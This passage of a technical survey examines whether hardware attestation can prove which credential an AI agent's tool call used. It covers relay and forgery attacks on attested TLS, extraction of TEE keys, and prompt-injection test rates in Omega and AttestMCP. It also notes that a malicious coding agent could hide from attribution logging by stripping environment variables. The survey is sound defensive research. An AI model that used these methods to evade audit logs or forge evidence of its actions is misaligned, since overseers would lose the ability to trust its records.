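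Attestation shows which code is running but not who controls the machine, so a stranger could run the same enclave and wait for the organiser's password. Matetic and colleagues therefore had the organiser and the assistant agree on a secret beforehand, which the assistant typed into the enclave. Alice's protocol requires her to sign in for a similar reason.

The system has a major practical advantage in that it works without the mail service's cooperation or knowledge. This is a weakness for an auditor, because the payroll log would be as ambiguous as if Alice had given the assistant her password directly. Matetic and colleagues proposed that the enclave sign a log of every request and reply, which is an early form of call receipt. To stop anyone from suppressing entries, the enclave could also wait for an independent backup service to confirm each one before continuing. Alice's runtime could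 similarly withhold her record until someone outside the company had a copy of the receipt.

Their measurements also show roughly how much code an auditor would have to review. The mail enclave had about 52,900 lines, of which 51,000 belonged to a published encryption library and only 1,900 were specific to lending a mailbox.

### Steele's App Attest demonstration

*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 1 December 2026) demonstrated a related method for coding agents that run on an engineer's Mac and use AWS. The method is meant to let a company distinguish the engineer's actions from the agent's.

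The demonstration relies on App Attest, an Apple service that helps a server confirm that requests come from an unmodified copy of an app. Apple extended it to Macs this year with macOS 27. According to Apple, the app creates a key in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of Apple's hardware, and asks Apple to certify it. The app can then attach a signed statement to its requests.

Steele's app is a small command-line tool that obtains AWS credentials. When a program on the laptop requests them, the tool looks for environment variables, such as `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, that coding agents set when they start other programs. It sends what it finds to a login server that Steele built. The server puts the result in a signed token, and AWS copies it to CloudTrail, its activity log.

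The published log entry is for a call that asks AWS who the caller is. It identifies the user as "aidan" and the agent as "amp", a coding agent, and includes the agent's session number and the laptop's serial number. This is more than most of the systems described so far would record, and an investigator could use the session number to find the conversation that led to a file's deletion. The entry's `agent_evidence` field is set to "env", which apparently means the tool identified the agent from environment variables.

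Steele explains that a malicious agent could start the tool without those environment variables and disguise which program had started it. The tool would find no sign of an agent, and the log would attribute the call to the engineer alone. App Attest would still work correctly, because it attests to the tool's code, which would be unmodified, and not to the environment variables, which the agent can change.

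Steele therefore calls the agent detection best-effort and intends it for improving operations, not for restricting access. The post also suggests that a company could let engineers read certain files but deny their agents the same access. Such a rule would stop only agents that don't try to hide. An AI wrote all the code, and Steele had not reviewed it closely, so the demonstration shows that the method is feasible but provides little evidence about its security.

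App Attest also identifies software less precisely than a TEE measurement does. In *AppAttest for MacOS27*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer explains that the key is tied to identifiers for the developer's team and the signed app. If so, a server would need further evidence to tell one release of the tool from another. Ganesan's scheme of assurance levels ranks App Attest below a TEE because the rest of the computer's software isn't isolated. It is also unclear how much App Attest establishes about that software. In a post listed under Apple's *App Attest & DeviceCheck*, a developer asked whether the Secure Enclave itself enforces the Mac's system protections or the attestation just repeats what the operating system reports, but the listing showed no replies.

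The attested tool also passes the credentials to the program that asked for them, and that program makes the AWS call. App Attest therefore supports a claim about how the credentials were obtained, but any program on the laptop could have used them. In Alice's protocol, the attested runtime sends the request itself and never gives the key to other software.

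## How an attestation can be redirected or forged

The protocol for Alice's call works only if the authorization server receives a true report from the runtime that holds the private key. An attacker can pass off a genuine report as evidence about a different machine or connection, or sign a false report with a stolen hardware key. The report's signature is valid in both cases.

### Attested TLS

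In an ordinary TLS connection, the server presents a certificate that ties its public key to a name, such as payroll.example. The client learns whose server it has reached but nothing about the software it runs. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence to the connection. Before Alice signs in, her device could use this evidence to check that it has reached the approved tool runtime. The authorization server could make the same check when the runtime registers its key.

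Sardar (2026), in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, distinguishes three forms of attested TLS by whether the hardware signs the evidence before, during or after the handshake. The handshake is the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys.

| When the hardware signs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | TLS stays as it is, and the server can reuse the evidence | The evidence may be old, so it says little about the machine's state when the connection opens |
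| During the handshake | The evidence can include the client's nonce, and the two sides need no separate exchange | The keys that will encrypt the application's data don't exist yet |
| After the handshake | The evidence can include a value derived from the finished session, and the client can ask for new evidence later | The client has to hold back confidential data until it has checked the evidence |

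Signing during the handshake saves a round trip, but the gain is often small. Sardar cites measurements by Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems in which opening a connection and producing the evidence took a median of 140 milliseconds on AMD SEV-SNP and 1,020 on Intel TDX. Checking the TDX evidence took another 340. A plain network connection to a neighbouring machine took less than 2 milliseconds. The saving could matter more between continents, where each round trip takes much longer.

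### Diversion to another genuine machine

In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026), Sardar, Moustafa and Aura formally analysed two protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF draft that uses the same approach but adds fresh attestation evidence. Both protocols send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. They conclude that one compromised TEE anywhere could be enough to break the security of all such connections.

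If other companies use the same vendor's runtime, Alice's connection could end at one of their machines, or at a server in an attacker's home, and the measurement would still match. The attacker gains little as long as the hardware protects the code, because the runtime will handle her token as it would on the company's server. The danger is an attacker who physically controls the other machine and can extract secrets from it.

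The obvious remedy is to keep checking certificates. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026) lists this as a goal for attested TLS, along with tying the evidence to an identifier the infrastructure provider has assigned to the machine. If Alice's device also required a certificate in the company's name, an attacker would need that certificate's private key as well as a machine with the right software.

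### Relaying a genuine machine's evidence

In a relay attack, the client connects to the attacker's machine. The attacker forwards the client's challenge to a genuine server and returns that server's evidence. The client accepts the evidence and sends its data to the attacker.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) tests seven ways to tie evidence to a connection during the handshake. It uses ProVerif, a program that searches an abstract model of a protocol for attacks by someone who controls the network. The starting model already included fixes for the diversion attacks, so any attack ProVerif found would be a separate problem.

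Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, give the property that should hold. For any evidence *e* and secrets *x* and *y*:

Client(*e*, *x*) ∧ Server(*e*, *y*) → *x* = *y*

If the client accepts *e* on a connection with secret *x*, and the server produced *e* on a connection with secret *y*, then *x* and *y* must be the same. In a relay they differ, because the client shares *x* with the attacker and the attacker shares *y* with the server.

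TLS derives several secrets in turn, so the researchers defined the property at three levels. The weakest concerns the first secret the two sides share, the middle one the key that encrypts the client's last handshake message, and the strongest the key that encrypts the client's application data, which for Alice would include her sign-in. None of the seven methods prevented relay attacks. The researchers propose a change to the handshake that would reach the middle level, and they think the strongest may be out of reach for evidence signed during the handshake. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a post for the confidential-computing company Anjuna, attributes this to the server sending its evidence before the key for application data exists.

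The difficulty of the attack depends on what the server puts in the report data. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) reports that Meta's system used only a nonce from the client's opening TLS message. An attacker could forward that nonce to a genuine server and would not need to steal a key. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed the system extensively, but without formal methods, and had missed the flaw. SC Media UK identifies the system as Private Processing, which Meta built for WhatsApp. Meta's updated specification adds the server's public key to the report data.

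When the report data contains the public key, an attacker has to steal the matching private key to complete the handshake. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* describes such a case in Cocos AI, a system for running confidential AI workloads. An attacker might get the key through physical access to the server or through a side channel, by inferring it from indirect signs such as timing, and could then impersonate the attested service. The flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel machines, and there was no patch when the entry appeared on 26 March 2026.

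Cocos AI's developers accepted the finding. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina explain that their evidence proves that a genuine TEE generated a particular public key, but attestation provides no further protection if the private key leaks. They plan to adopt the researchers' change to the handshake, and to look into signing evidence afterwards. They also point out that an attacker has to both break the TEE's memory protection and intercept the connection. This is a fair defence of their system, but it would not have applied to one that used only a nonce.

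Responses elsewhere have varied:

- The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, had adopted a trial implementation, whose maintainers archived it on 22 July.
- The IETF draft's authors withdrew it the next day.
- Edgeless Systems published an advisory about relay attacks on Contrast, its container product, on 29 July.
- Privasys, another confidential-computing developer, moved two of its code libraries to after-handshake attestation on 4 September.

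In their September draft, Sardar and colleagues still list Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. They also count 14 published advisories about attestation during the handshake, though some concern ordinary programming errors. One of the worst flaws was in Cocos AI's check for AMD machines, which could accept evidence with empty report data. Such evidence isn't tied to any key, so an attacker wouldn't need to steal one.

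### Binding to the key and binding to the session

After-handshake attestation can tie the evidence to one session as well as to a key. The design in Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, relies on a TLS exporter, a function that lets both ends of a finished connection derive the same value from its secrets. With *c* for the context of the request, which can include a nonce from the verifier, the server computes:

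- *E* = TLS-Exporter("Attestation", *c*, 32)
- binding value = Hash(public key ‖ *E*)

The server puts the binding value in its evidence, and the client computes the same value from its own end of the connection.

An attacker who relays traffic between Alice's device and the runtime creates two sessions, each with its own *E*. The runtime's attestation report includes the *E* from its session with the attacker, so Alice's device sees that it doesn't match its own. Stealing the runtime's private key doesn't help, because the attacker still can't make the hardware sign a report containing the *E* from Alice's session. An attacker who controls the code inside the TEE could make the hardware sign that report.

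The design still assumes that the private key never leaves the TEE. If a proxy outside the TEE handles the TLS connection, attesting the TEE doesn't show who controls that key, so Sardar, Fossati and colleagues also require the evidence to include a hash of the public key. The hash links the attested code to a specific key, but whether the private key stays inside the TEE depends entirely on that code.

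As of March 2026, Sardar and colleagues knew of no attacks on after-handshake attestation, and Google and Microsoft already use forms of it. Sardar is an author of both the after-handshake design and the criticism of its rival, so he has a stake in the outcome. But others can check the case against signing during the handshake by rerunning the ProVerif models, and several of the affected developers have confirmed the flaw.

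The IETF's group for this work is SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport). Its charter forbids changes to existing TLS messages or to the way TLS derives keys, which rules out the more thorough repairs to evidence signed during the handshake. The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page shows that by late September the group had adopted only a document on goals and use cases. The two competing designs were still individual drafts, revised on 19 and 20 September.

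Van Lare recommends attesting each machine first, giving it a shared secret if it passes, and using that secret to set up the connection. Anjuna sells a product built this way. According to the post, this also defeats diversion, because an impostor with identical software would never receive the secret. But an impostor running that software in a genuine TEE can pass attestation too. The party that releases the secret therefore has to check both the machine's identity and its software.

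In Alice's protocol, the report data contains a nonce and *H*, the hash of the runtime's public key. This binds the report to the key but not to a session. An attacker gains nothing just by forwarding the report to the authorization server, because the server records *H* and the attacker can't sign with the matching private key.

Once the server has approved *H* for 24 hours, someone who steals the private key can use it without presenting a report, so adding a session value at registration would not stop them. A session value would be more useful when Alice signs in, if her device checks the runtime's attestation, because it would stop her from sending her sign-in to a relay. To limit the use of a stolen key, the company would have to shorten the 24-hour approval or have the runtime create new keys more often.

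### Forging a report with a stolen hardware key

*WireTap*, *Battering RAM* and *TEE.fail* each attacked the hardware with an interposer, a small device between the processor and its memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) built its interposer from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

The attack exploits the deterministic memory encryption in server processors. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted values, so someone who watches the traffic can learn from the repetitions. This design was a compromise that allowed more memory to be protected. Intel's earlier version for personal computers did not have this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes, compared with a terabyte for the server version. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the encryption on existing processors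 with an update.

WireTap came first, at the end of September 2025. The attack costs under $1,000 and takes under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer at Ritual, a company that uses TEEs. WireTap yielded a key that could sign false reports for Intel SGX on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. The researchers used such a report to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain system, and received a secret meant only for genuine enclaves. Battering RAM also targeted SGX on DDR4 machines with third-generation Xeon processors, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025).

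TEE.fail followed in October and extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. On Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that let them sign any SGX or TDX report. The key came from a machine with Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a verifier would have had no reason to reject the reports. According to the Ritual developer, they forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level. They could also present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own while running a GPU workload with no protection.

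On SEV-SNP machines with AMD's newest server processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a common encryption library running inside a protected virtual machine, but they did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. Alice's runtime runs on SEV-SNP, so a similar attack could expose the private key behind *H*. A relay attack requires stealing that key, but having it would not let the attacker write a report with a false measurement.

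According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, Intel and AMD both responded that these products are not meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel issued no CVE number, and according to the Ritual developer, AMD plans no firmware update. Both companies assume that the data centre's operator keeps attackers away from the machines. Chuang and colleagues reply that many people use TEEs precisely so that they don't have to trust the operator. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, takes a middle position. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) says that the technology has known weaknesses and no security certifications but still makes attacks harder.

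Fabricked, a 2026 attack on AMD SEV-SNP (CVE-2025-54510), has a severity score of 5.9 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare this with the 7.5 for the Cocos AI flaw and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of confidential computing. Comparing these scores has limited value. TEE.fail allows an attacker to forge reports outright, but it has no score because the chipmakers put it out of scope. The Cocos AI attack also requires stealing a key from a TEE, and the hardware attacks are one way to steal it.

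### Which claims about Alice's call survive

An attacker who copies the runtime's private key from memory can use it with the authorization server, which has already approved *H*. Given evidence of a user's sign-in, the attacker can request tokens as the runtime and sign valid proofs for them. An attacker with a leaked attestation key from a platform that the authorization server accepts can create a key pair on an ordinary computer, sign a report containing the approved measurement and the new key's hash, and register it. Both attacks violate the assumption that the private key exists only inside the approved runtime.

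The attacker could be the company itself, which controls the sign-in page and the authorization server. With a forged report, it could run a version of the runtime that retries with the service account while showing the auditor flawless evidence that it is running a version that doesn't.

| Claim | What the auditor loses | What the payroll service can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Issuance | Evidence that only the approved runtime can use the token | The authorization server's signature, Alice's name and the permissions |
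| Possession | Evidence that the approved runtime held the key | That whoever sent the request held the key |
| Use | The receipt, because anyone with the key could have written it | That it accepted Alice's token for this request |
| Exclusivity | Everything that followed from reading the source code | Only the requests that reached payroll, under any account |
| Approval | Nothing, because attestation did not establish it | Nothing |

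The payroll service's checks still limit the damage. A token for Alice gives access only to her own record, and only for 5 minutes. No attestation report, true or false, will make payroll accept it for Bob's record. This protection comes from the authorization server's signature and its check of what Alice may see. It fails if the attacker also controls that server, and it doesn't cover the service account, which has its own credential.

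An attacker who copies the runtime's key can use it until the runtime restarts with a new key and the server removes the old *H* from its records. The attacker would then have to steal the new key. Someone with a leaked attestation key, however, can keep registering new keys until the authorization server stops accepting that platform.

A leak also casts doubt on old records. If an attestation key leaks in December, an auditor can't tell from the signature on a report dated September whether the hardware signed it then or an attacker signed it after the leak. The nonce helps only if the auditor trusts the authorization server's record of when the nonce was issued, and in this example the company keeps that record. An independent party could solve this by storing a hash of each report on the day the server receives it.

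### Revoking a platform's keys

Each Intel or AMD platform normally has its own attestation keys, so a leak from one machine does not let the attacker sign as another. A verifier can reject a compromised platform once it learns about the leak. But that may take a long time, because an interposer attack need not change anything the verifier can see, and the machine Chuang and colleagues attacked had passed every check.

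Revoking a machine's keys doesn't repair its hardware. An attacker with physical control of the machine can attack it again after it receives new keys, or buy another. Revocation therefore helps clean up after a known leak but is a poor way to keep out such an attacker. It works much better when the verifier accepts only a short list of machines, because the attacker then has to get access to one of them.

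### Proving where the machine is

Since processor makers rely on the data centre for physical security, a verifier needs evidence that the machine is in one, which the attestation report alone often doesn't provide. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares several providers. For its ordinary protected virtual machines, Google signed the firmware but nothing that tied the processor to Google's premises. The Ritual developer argues that anyone could run the same firmware in a basement and get a report that looks like Google's. Microsoft's Azure adds a signature showing that the machine is in Azure, but the processor's launch measurement there covers Microsoft's software, not the customer's. An AWS Nitro attestation identifies AWS as the operator because AWS signs it.

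Intel has designed a more general method, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data centre operator signs a statement that it controls the platform with a particular identifier. A factory reset gives the platform a new identifier, so reports signed with a key stolen earlier would not match the operator's new statement. When the post appeared, the tools for it had not shipped, and AMD had announced nothing equivalent.

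Proof of Cloud, an alliance that includes several blockchain projects, instead has people confirm that a particular provider controls particular hardware. This can work without the provider's signature, but someone has to verify each processor, and the alliance did not yet have a searchable public register.

For Alice's runtime, the simplest option is a list of approved chips. Miladinovic and colleagues include the chip's identifier among the SEV-SNP report fields that a policy can check, so the authorization server could accept only the servers that the company rents. This would stop diversion to an attacker's own machine, as well as any report forged with a key from an unlisted chip. But somebody has to supply the list, and Sardar and colleagues record an open question among SEAT participants about how the party checking the evidence learns which identifiers are legitimate. The cloud operator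 is the natural source, but it may move the company's virtual machine to different hardware, and the list would have to change each time.

How much this reassures the auditor depends on who might be attacking. Evidence that the machine is in the cloud operator's building protects well against the company, which rents the server and can't easily attach an interposer to it, but not against the operator's staff, who can reach the machines. A government could also compel the operator to cooperate in secret, as the Ritual developer points out. If the company ran the runtime in its own building, proof of location would only confirm that the party under audit had physical access.

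### Requiring two independent roots

A verifier could require two signatures that trace back to different organisations, so that one leaked key isn't enough to forge an attestation. The borrowed NVIDIA attestation in TEE.fail shows how this can fail. The GPU's evidence was genuine but came from another computer, and the processor's evidence that should have tied the two together was forged. Each piece of evidence has to refer to the same machine and key in a way that an attacker who has broken one root can't fake. Proof of Cloud has specified, but not yet deployed, a design that tries to do this by linking a processor's evidence to a TPM, the security chip described earlier.

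Running the call on two machines from different makers would be a mistake here. Requiring them to agree would expose a single forged report that changed the answer, but Alice's token would be in the memory of both machines, so an attacker could steal it by compromising either one. Comparing the answers also wouldn't show that the call used only Alice's token, since both machines could return the right record even if one had also used the service account.

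A better pair for Alice's call would be AMD's signature on the measurement and a signed statement from the cloud operator, both covering *H* and the chip's identifier. The company controls neither, so it would need the operator's help as well as a leaked AMD key to deceive the auditor. The second signature adds almost no protection against the operator itself, which can sign its own statement and has physical access to the chip. To guard against both the company and the operator, the auditor would need evidence from a party independent of them, such as the payroll service if an outside vendor runs it on its own servers.

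## Agent systems that use attestation, and what they attest

Even if nobody has forged or redirected an attestation report, it identifies only what the system's designers chose to include. Forough and colleagues used nine security goals to assess seven systems that protect language models and agents. None of those goals concerns whose authority a tool call used. The closest is provenance, which covers where a result came from and which attested components influenced it.

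The agent systems below produce evidence that identifies code, models, policies or servers. An auditor could not use any of it to determine which credential was used to retrieve Alice's record. Some of it would still help, for example by showing that an agent could not have requested anyone else's record.

### Omega: many agents in one protected machine

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* describes Omega, a platform that runs many agents in a single protected virtual machine and isolates them from each other inside it. Giving each agent its own SEV-SNP virtual machine would also protect them, but according to the paper, each machine takes about 18 seconds to boot, and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 of them on one server.

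SEV-SNP lets software in one virtual machine run at different privilege levels, and the hardware stops less privileged software from reading the memory of more privileged software. Omega's design uses three levels:

- Level 0, the most privileged, contains a small monitor that measures other software as it loads and controls access to memory.
- Level 1 contains the platform and an orchestrator, which starts agents, checks their actions and writes the log.
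- Level 2 contains the agents and language models. Agents have no direct access to the network, so every tool call has to go through level 1.

Attesting everything for each request would be slow. In the researchers' tests, it took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega therefore measures each part once and reuses the result, which the researchers call differential attestation. For Alice, it would work like this:

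1. When the machine boots, the monitor measures the platform's software, and the platform checks the GPU's attestation.
2. The first time Alice uses the system, her device sends a nonce. Omega returns a hardware-signed report with the report data described earlier. Her device checks it and uses the public key it covers to set up an encrypted channel.
3. Alice sends a request, a policy and another nonce. Omega runs the agent, then hashes the request, the policy and the result.
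4. Omega combines these hashes with the stored measurements of the agent, its model and its own policy, and returns a report that covers them all.

For later requests, Omega has to measure only the new input and output, which takes about 0.2 seconds.

The researchers used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to prove that if the final report passes verification, a genuine Omega instance computed that result for that request. The theorem includes a user only as the person who checks the report. The event representing the computation includes the request, the result and the software configuration, but no user.

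The attestation steps authenticate Omega to Alice and don't require her to prove who she is. If Bob sent the same request and policy, and the agent used the service account, his report could differ from hers only in the nonce.

### What Omega records and restricts

Omega keeps a tamper-evident log for each application. According to *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, its provenance records link each output to "its identity, input, context, and policy". The identity here is the agent's, a digest of its code, model and other components. The log covers:

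- when agents start and stop, and which tasks they receive;
- their calls to models, tools and other agents;
- each policy decision and each result.

The list doesn't include the user or the credential. An auditor with this log could confirm that the agent called the payroll tool for employee 4417 and that the policy allowed the call, but not whether the outgoing request contained Alice's token or the service account's key.

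The policies would help Alice more than the log. They can restrict which server an agent calls, which function it uses, what arguments it sends and how many times it makes the call. Whoever provides the agent can also leave blanks in a policy for the user to fill in. Alice's policy might look like this:

```
allow :- endpointIs("payroll.example")
       ∧ functionIs("read_record")
       ∧ eq(argVal("employee"), 4417)
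       ∧ le(numCalls("read_record"), 1)
```

The final report covers this policy, so an auditor could conclude that the agent requested only Alice's record from payroll, even if the request used the service account. This would prevent the confused deputy problem for that call without identifying the credential. But Bob could also put 4417 in his policy, so something else has to check that the requester is Alice.

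In tests of Omega with planted instructions, about 98% of attempts caused a malicious tool call without a policy, and none did with one. For attacks that changed the amount of a bank transfer, the policy required the user to confirm, so that result depends on the user refusing. The tests are good evidence that Omega enforces its rules, but weaker evidence that a company would write the right ones, because the researchers wrote policies to suit each type of attack. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds.

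A more serious limitation is that the prototype did not yet have the privilege levels. The researchers tested it without that isolation or the measured boot process, and separately estimated that the isolation would take up at most 0.03% of a task's total time. The prototype started an agent in roughly a tenth of a second, about 181 times faster than a separate protected virtual machine, but its agents took 36% longer per step than agents in ordinary containers.

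Omega's threat model excludes physical attacks, side channels and denial of service, so attacks such as TEE.fail are out of scope. It also assumes that a component that has passed its checks will keep behaving as expected. An attacker who took over the orchestrator through a bug would control the software that writes the log.

### AgenTEE: attesting each part to its owner

Separate virtual machines are more practical when there are only a few of them. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running an agent on a user's own device. The system uses a newer Arm technology, the Confidential Compute Architecture, to put the agent, the language model and the third-party applications the agent calls into separate protected virtual machines.

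Each machine starts from a public image and sends its attestation to the owner of the component inside, who checks it and then sends the private data, such as model weights or prompts. An application's provider could deliver an API key in the same way. The provider would then know which software had received the key, and the agent could not read the key from the application's memory. This is partial evidence for a possession claim, but the credential would belong to the provider rather than to Alice.

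The user types requests into an ordinary program outside the protected machines. In AgenTEE's threat model, users trust this program but providers do not. The payroll provider would therefore have hardware evidence about its own application but not about who typed the request.

Abdollahi and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 5.15% compared with running the parts as ordinary processes. They used a prototype because Arm hardware with this technology was not yet on sale.

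### Proof-of-guardrail: attesting a safety check

Jin and colleagues' system, described earlier, attests only that a public safety filter ran for a particular question and reply.

In tests, generating replies and running the filter took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. Creating the attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. At that speed, a chatbot could provide a new attestation with every message.

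The demonstration used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, as a Telegram bot. The bot works for the developer who runs it, and other people who chat with it can ask for a proof. The developer presumably supplies the credentials for the bot's tool calls. The measurement leaves out the developer's private agent, and would also leave out any credentials that came with it.

A modified version could cover credentials. The measured program already sits between the agent and its tools, so it could include a hash of the token it used alongside the hash of the question and reply. The program itself would also have to attach the token to each tool call and block any other route to the tools.

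Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters they tested, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their data. The filter has to be public so that users can check its measurement, but publishing it also lets a malicious developer look for harmful replies that pass it.

### AttestMCP: certifying the tool server

MCP servers declare their own capabilities, and clients cannot verify them. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, an MCP extension in which a server obtains a certificate from a "capability authority". A company such as an AI platform vendor would run this authority. The certificate contains the server's name, its permitted capabilities, the issuer, two dates and a signature. Each message carries the server's name, the time, a nonce and a keyed hash.

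The AttestMCP extension uses ordinary certificates and keyed hashes, with no hardware evidence, although Forough and colleagues list it as "TEE-backed". To certify a commercial server, the authority checks who controls its domain name. The company could keep using the same certificate after replacing the server's code with a version that retries with the service account.

Neither the certificate nor the message in AttestMCP has a field for a user. The most relevant feature for Alice is a label that shows where a prompt came from. MCP lets a server ask the client's language model to respond to a prompt, and the server can present that prompt as if the user had written it. The label shows the client that the prompt came from the server, so the client could distinguish it from a user's instructions, but the label doesn't identify the user.

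The researchers tested 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 312 from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two existing sets of attacks on agents, and wrote 137 specifically for MCP. The percentages below are the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Direct tool calls, without MCP | MCP | AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in data the agent reads | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated replies from a tool | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
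| One server influencing calls to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Server prompts presented as the user's | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The 8.7% result may overstate the protection that a normal deployment would get. Maloyan and Namiot give the same figure elsewhere for strict isolation, which blocks all data from passing between servers. Agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks under strict isolation, compared with 94.2% under ordinary MCP. By default, AttestMCP asks the user before data passes from one server to another. Maloyan and Namiot report that, with this default, 31.7% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 87.4% of their tasks.

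They also assume that users read these requests carefully, and they tested no attacks designed to defeat AttestMCP itself. The three language models they used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

In a related design, the agent's own software decides which servers and tools the agent may use. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a component that does this for Enclawed, an agent product from Metere's company. Before the first tool call, the component looks for a signed declaration of the server's identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. The component accepts only signatures from keys on a fixed list, and each key is valid only for certain sensitivity levels.

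The component also has a list of permitted tools for each server. In Metere's main example, an agent can search Gmail and draft messages, but if it tries to delete everything, the component blocks the request before it reaches the network. Google doesn't publish the signed document, so for Gmail the component relies on settings that Enclawed has signed.

This design assumes that each installation has one operator or organisation, so its evidence doesn't have to distinguish between users. For example, a company could permit a tool that reads payroll records and log every decision to admit a server. The tool would be permitted whether the server behind it used the user's token or a service account.

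### Draft tokens and certificates for agents

The Entity Attestation Token allows extra fields, and two individual IETF drafts propose some for AI agents. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) defines fields for a hash of the model, its training data, the policy on what inputs it accepts, and the addresses it may call. It also defines an `owner_id` field, the closest any of these systems comes to naming a delegating user.

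A token for Alice's assistant might include:

```
{
  "swname": "hr-assistant",
  "ai_model_hash": { "alg": "SHA-384", "hash": "mouMfW1eTz..." },
  "owner_id": "alice@company.example",
  "allowed_apis": ["https://payroll.example"]
}
```

The draft defines this field inconsistently, once as the "identity of principal" and once as the "resource owner", which is OAuth's term for the person who grants access. It doesn't specify how the signer would establish that Alice is the owner or that she delegated anything, and its complete sample token omits the field. It also has no fields for a particular tool call or credential, so every statement in the token above could be true even if the runtime used the service account.

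A runtime that serves several hundred people would also need a different token for each person, or another way to tie each call to a person. One of the draft's examples labels a platform's hardware identifier "User/Platform ID", which a reader could easily mistake for the user's identity.

The February 2026 version of this draft was due to expire on 27 August. The other draft, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025), covers attesting what an agent can do and what limits apply to it. It expired in December 2025. A company could not yet rely on either draft as a standard.

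*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes certificates that can be traced back to a principal. Each records the agent's model, a hash of its tools, and the identity of the person, organisation or agent that authorised it. An agent can authorise another agent but can't grant more authority than it has. If an agent acquires a new tool, the hash no longer matches and the certificate stops working. This addresses a gap in code attestation, because an agent can gain tools without any change to its program.

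If Alice authorised the assistant herself, the chain of certificates would lead to her. If the company authorised one assistant for all its employees, as it probably would, the chain would lead to the company. Before an agent uses a credential, the verifier checks that the agent is trusted enough to use a credential that sensitive, but not that the credential belongs to the person the agent is serving.

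### When one attested agent relies on another

Suppose Alice's assistant, A, passes her question to a payroll agent, B, which calls a tool runtime, C. Each runs in its own TEE. Alice's device has verified A, A has verified B, and B has verified C.

Alice can infer that C was running approved code when B checked it, but only if:

- she has reason to trust A's source code and its list of approved versions of B;
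- B's source code rejects any version of C that is not on B's own list, and she trusts that list too;
- each connection ended in the TEE that produced the evidence, with no relay in between;
- neither A nor B had been compromised since its own attestation.

Without these conditions, A has only B's claim about C. Even with them, A's information may be old. Suppose B accepts C's report for 24 hours and, just before that time is up, tells A that C has passed. If A stores the answer for another 24 hours, A could be relying on a check almost 48 hours old. Each further agent that stored the answer in the same way could add another day, unless the agents also passed on the time of the original check.

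Alice can't infer that C used her credential, because C's attestation identifies only its code. She also can't infer that B asked C for the right thing, because her request reaches B as ordinary language, and B might misunderstand it or follow instructions that an attacker has planted. Forough and colleagues note that no standard mechanism proves that the final action stayed within what the user originally authorised.

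They consider the general problem unsolved. A complete method would have to combine evidence about the code at each step with evidence about where the data came from, how recent the checks are, who has withdrawn permission, and how much authority each agent passed on. Omega avoids part of the problem by keeping its agents in one machine, where a single report can cover them all, but this doesn't help when the tool runtime is elsewhere.

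In the protocol described earlier for Alice's call, the authorization server would verify C directly and bind Alice's payroll token to C's key, so the protocol would not rely on A or B to check C. The token could also list A and B as earlier actors. B could still request the wrong record, but the token's permissions would limit what B could get.

### One unverifiable agent

Zhou proves a more general result about whether each agent in a chain ran the model it claimed to run. A TEE can provide evidence of this. Without one, a verifier can rerun the declared model on the recorded input and compare the outputs.

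Let *v*₀ be a person and *v*₁ to *v*ₙ a series of agents, each of which uses the previous one's output. Let *v*ₖ be the first agent that nobody can check. Zhou's theorem is that no one can trace the output of any later agent back to a legitimate computation that began with *v*₀, even if that later agent passes every check. The argument is short:

1. Nobody can check *v*ₖ, so it may have used a different model and produced a different output from the one it should have.
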